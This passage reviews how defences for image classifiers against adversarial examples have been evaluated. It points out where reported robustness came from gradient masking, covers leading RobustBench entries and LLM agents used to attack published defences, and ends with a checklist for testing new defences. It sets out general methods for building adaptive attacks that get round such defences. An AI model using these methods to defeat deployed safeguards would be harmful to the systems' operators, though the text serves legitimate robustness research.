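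The attack is a bigger problem, because FGSM takes a single step and Dang and colleagues added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 to the images after the attack. This noise can undo a perturbation that was computed without it. Outside the comparison of activation functions, they tried DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the latter with ten iterations. They report 81% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 83% under DeepFool for a network that scores 78.65% on clean images, but a working attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images.

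HardTanh's results are the clearest reason for caution. In a shorter training run, its accuracy was 59.18% on clean images and 59.09% under FGSM, so the attack had practically no effect. An adversarially trained network normally loses far more than a tenth of a point at this perturbation limit. The flat regions beyond HardTanh's caps may have hidden the gradient, or the added noise may have undone the attack. The activation comparison used neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations and is not sound evidence for or against bounded functions.

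### RobustBench and its leading entries

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known table is for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model without any added processing has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. That model is a very large residual network trained on 500 million artificial images. Most of the 13-point rise since 2021 seems to have come from such images and more computation. Rebuffi and colleagues' network and Stalder and colleagues' networks use Swish, which did worse than ReLU in the 2026 study of second derivatives, so the choice of activation function has evidently not decided the ranking.

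*MeanSparse* (2024), one of the leading entries, inserts an operator before the activation functions of a trained network. When a feature's value is close to its average, the operator replaces it with the average. This raised the accuracy of the 73.71% model to 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. However, the operator is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero. Using AutoPGD with a substitute gradient for the operator gave the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists, 73.10%, which is no improvement on the original model.

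Stalder and colleagues combine adversarial training with Gaussian noise, the other half of the 2017 defence, but they add the noise when the network classifies an image as well as during training. They use σ = 0.18, more than three times the 2017 value for CIFAR-10. The image then goes through up to 100 rounds of bilateral filtering, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by how near and how similar they are. This smooths away small variations and leaves edges sharp, because at their usual setting a neighbour that differs by 0.02 gets 92% of the full weight for similarity, while one that differs by 0.3 gets practically none.

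They argue that noise and filters fail in different cases. Noise moves an image out of a thin region of adversarial examples but not out of a thick one. A filter pulls a perturbed image back towards the original, which helps unless the adversarial region comes very close to the original. On a small network without adversarial training, combining the two gave a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains under four of the six kinds of test. That network kept 36.5% accuracy under a ten-step AutoPGD attack but only 18.9% under a 50-step attack that averaged the gradient over just two draws of the noise.

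With adversarial training added, the results at 8/255 were these:

| Network | Without noise and filters | With both, AutoAttack | With both, AutoAttack averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| Medium | 61.60 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| Medium, longer training | 64.40 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| Large | 71.41 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

Stalder and colleagues claim a gain of 0.6 points over the best earlier model without added processing, based on the middle column. In the right-hand column, which is the proper test for a randomised defence, the large network scores 0.7 points below that model. But it needed only about a third of the training computation, which may be the more valuable result.

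They also tried an adaptive attack, which the three papers on activation functions did not. It builds adversarial examples on images that were filtered but had no noise added. The defence still helped, but its unusually large advantage at bigger perturbations disappeared, and they suspect the filter had been masking gradients there. The attack took only ten steps. It also assumes that filtering a noiseless image gives the average result of filtering noisy ones, which is not true when the filter's weights depend on the pixel values. A longer attack that averages over real noise could lower the figures further.

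### Language models as attackers

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and few defences are tested this way by anyone but their inventors. In 2023 Carlini directed GPT-4, a language model, to write all the code for a successful attack on AI-Guardian, a published defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can attack defences on their own. An agent, a model that can run programs and react to the results, receives the code of a published defence and has to produce images that fool the defence.

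The agents broke most of the defences that had been rewritten as short, clean exercises, but only a small minority of those in their original research code. Much of the difficulty evidently came from working with untidy code. Language models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so the success rates from then are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Activation-based defences should be among the easier targets, because the decisive step in breaking them is often a small change to the program, such as replacing one function during the backward pass. Researchers could have an agent attack their defence before they publish it, although if the agent failed, that would do little to show that the defence is robust, as with any other failed attack.

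### Tests for a new activation-based defence

The mistakes in past evaluations suggest a fairly definite list of tests:

1. Train the same network with ReLU and give it the same tuning. Repeat each training run several times, and choose settings such as α or the cap on separate images. Rebuffi and colleagues, for example, set aside 1,024 images for such choices.
2. Run the full AutoAttack at a standard limit, and report clean accuracy beside the result. If the defence makes random choices, use the version that averages over them, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.
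3. Attack the activation function itself. Where it is flat, give it a slope in the backward pass. Where it jumps, estimate the general slope from many nearby points. If a final step leaves the order of the classes unchanged, remove it.
4. Check that the attack works. It should succeed on a copy of the network altered to contain adversarial examples, and none of the known signs of gradient masking should appear.
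5. Measure the smallest successful perturbation with a strong minimum-distance attack, in L2 and at least one other distance, for the defended network and the ReLU network alike.
6. Publish the code and the trained weights, and save the adversarial images so that a separate program can confirm their size and their labels.
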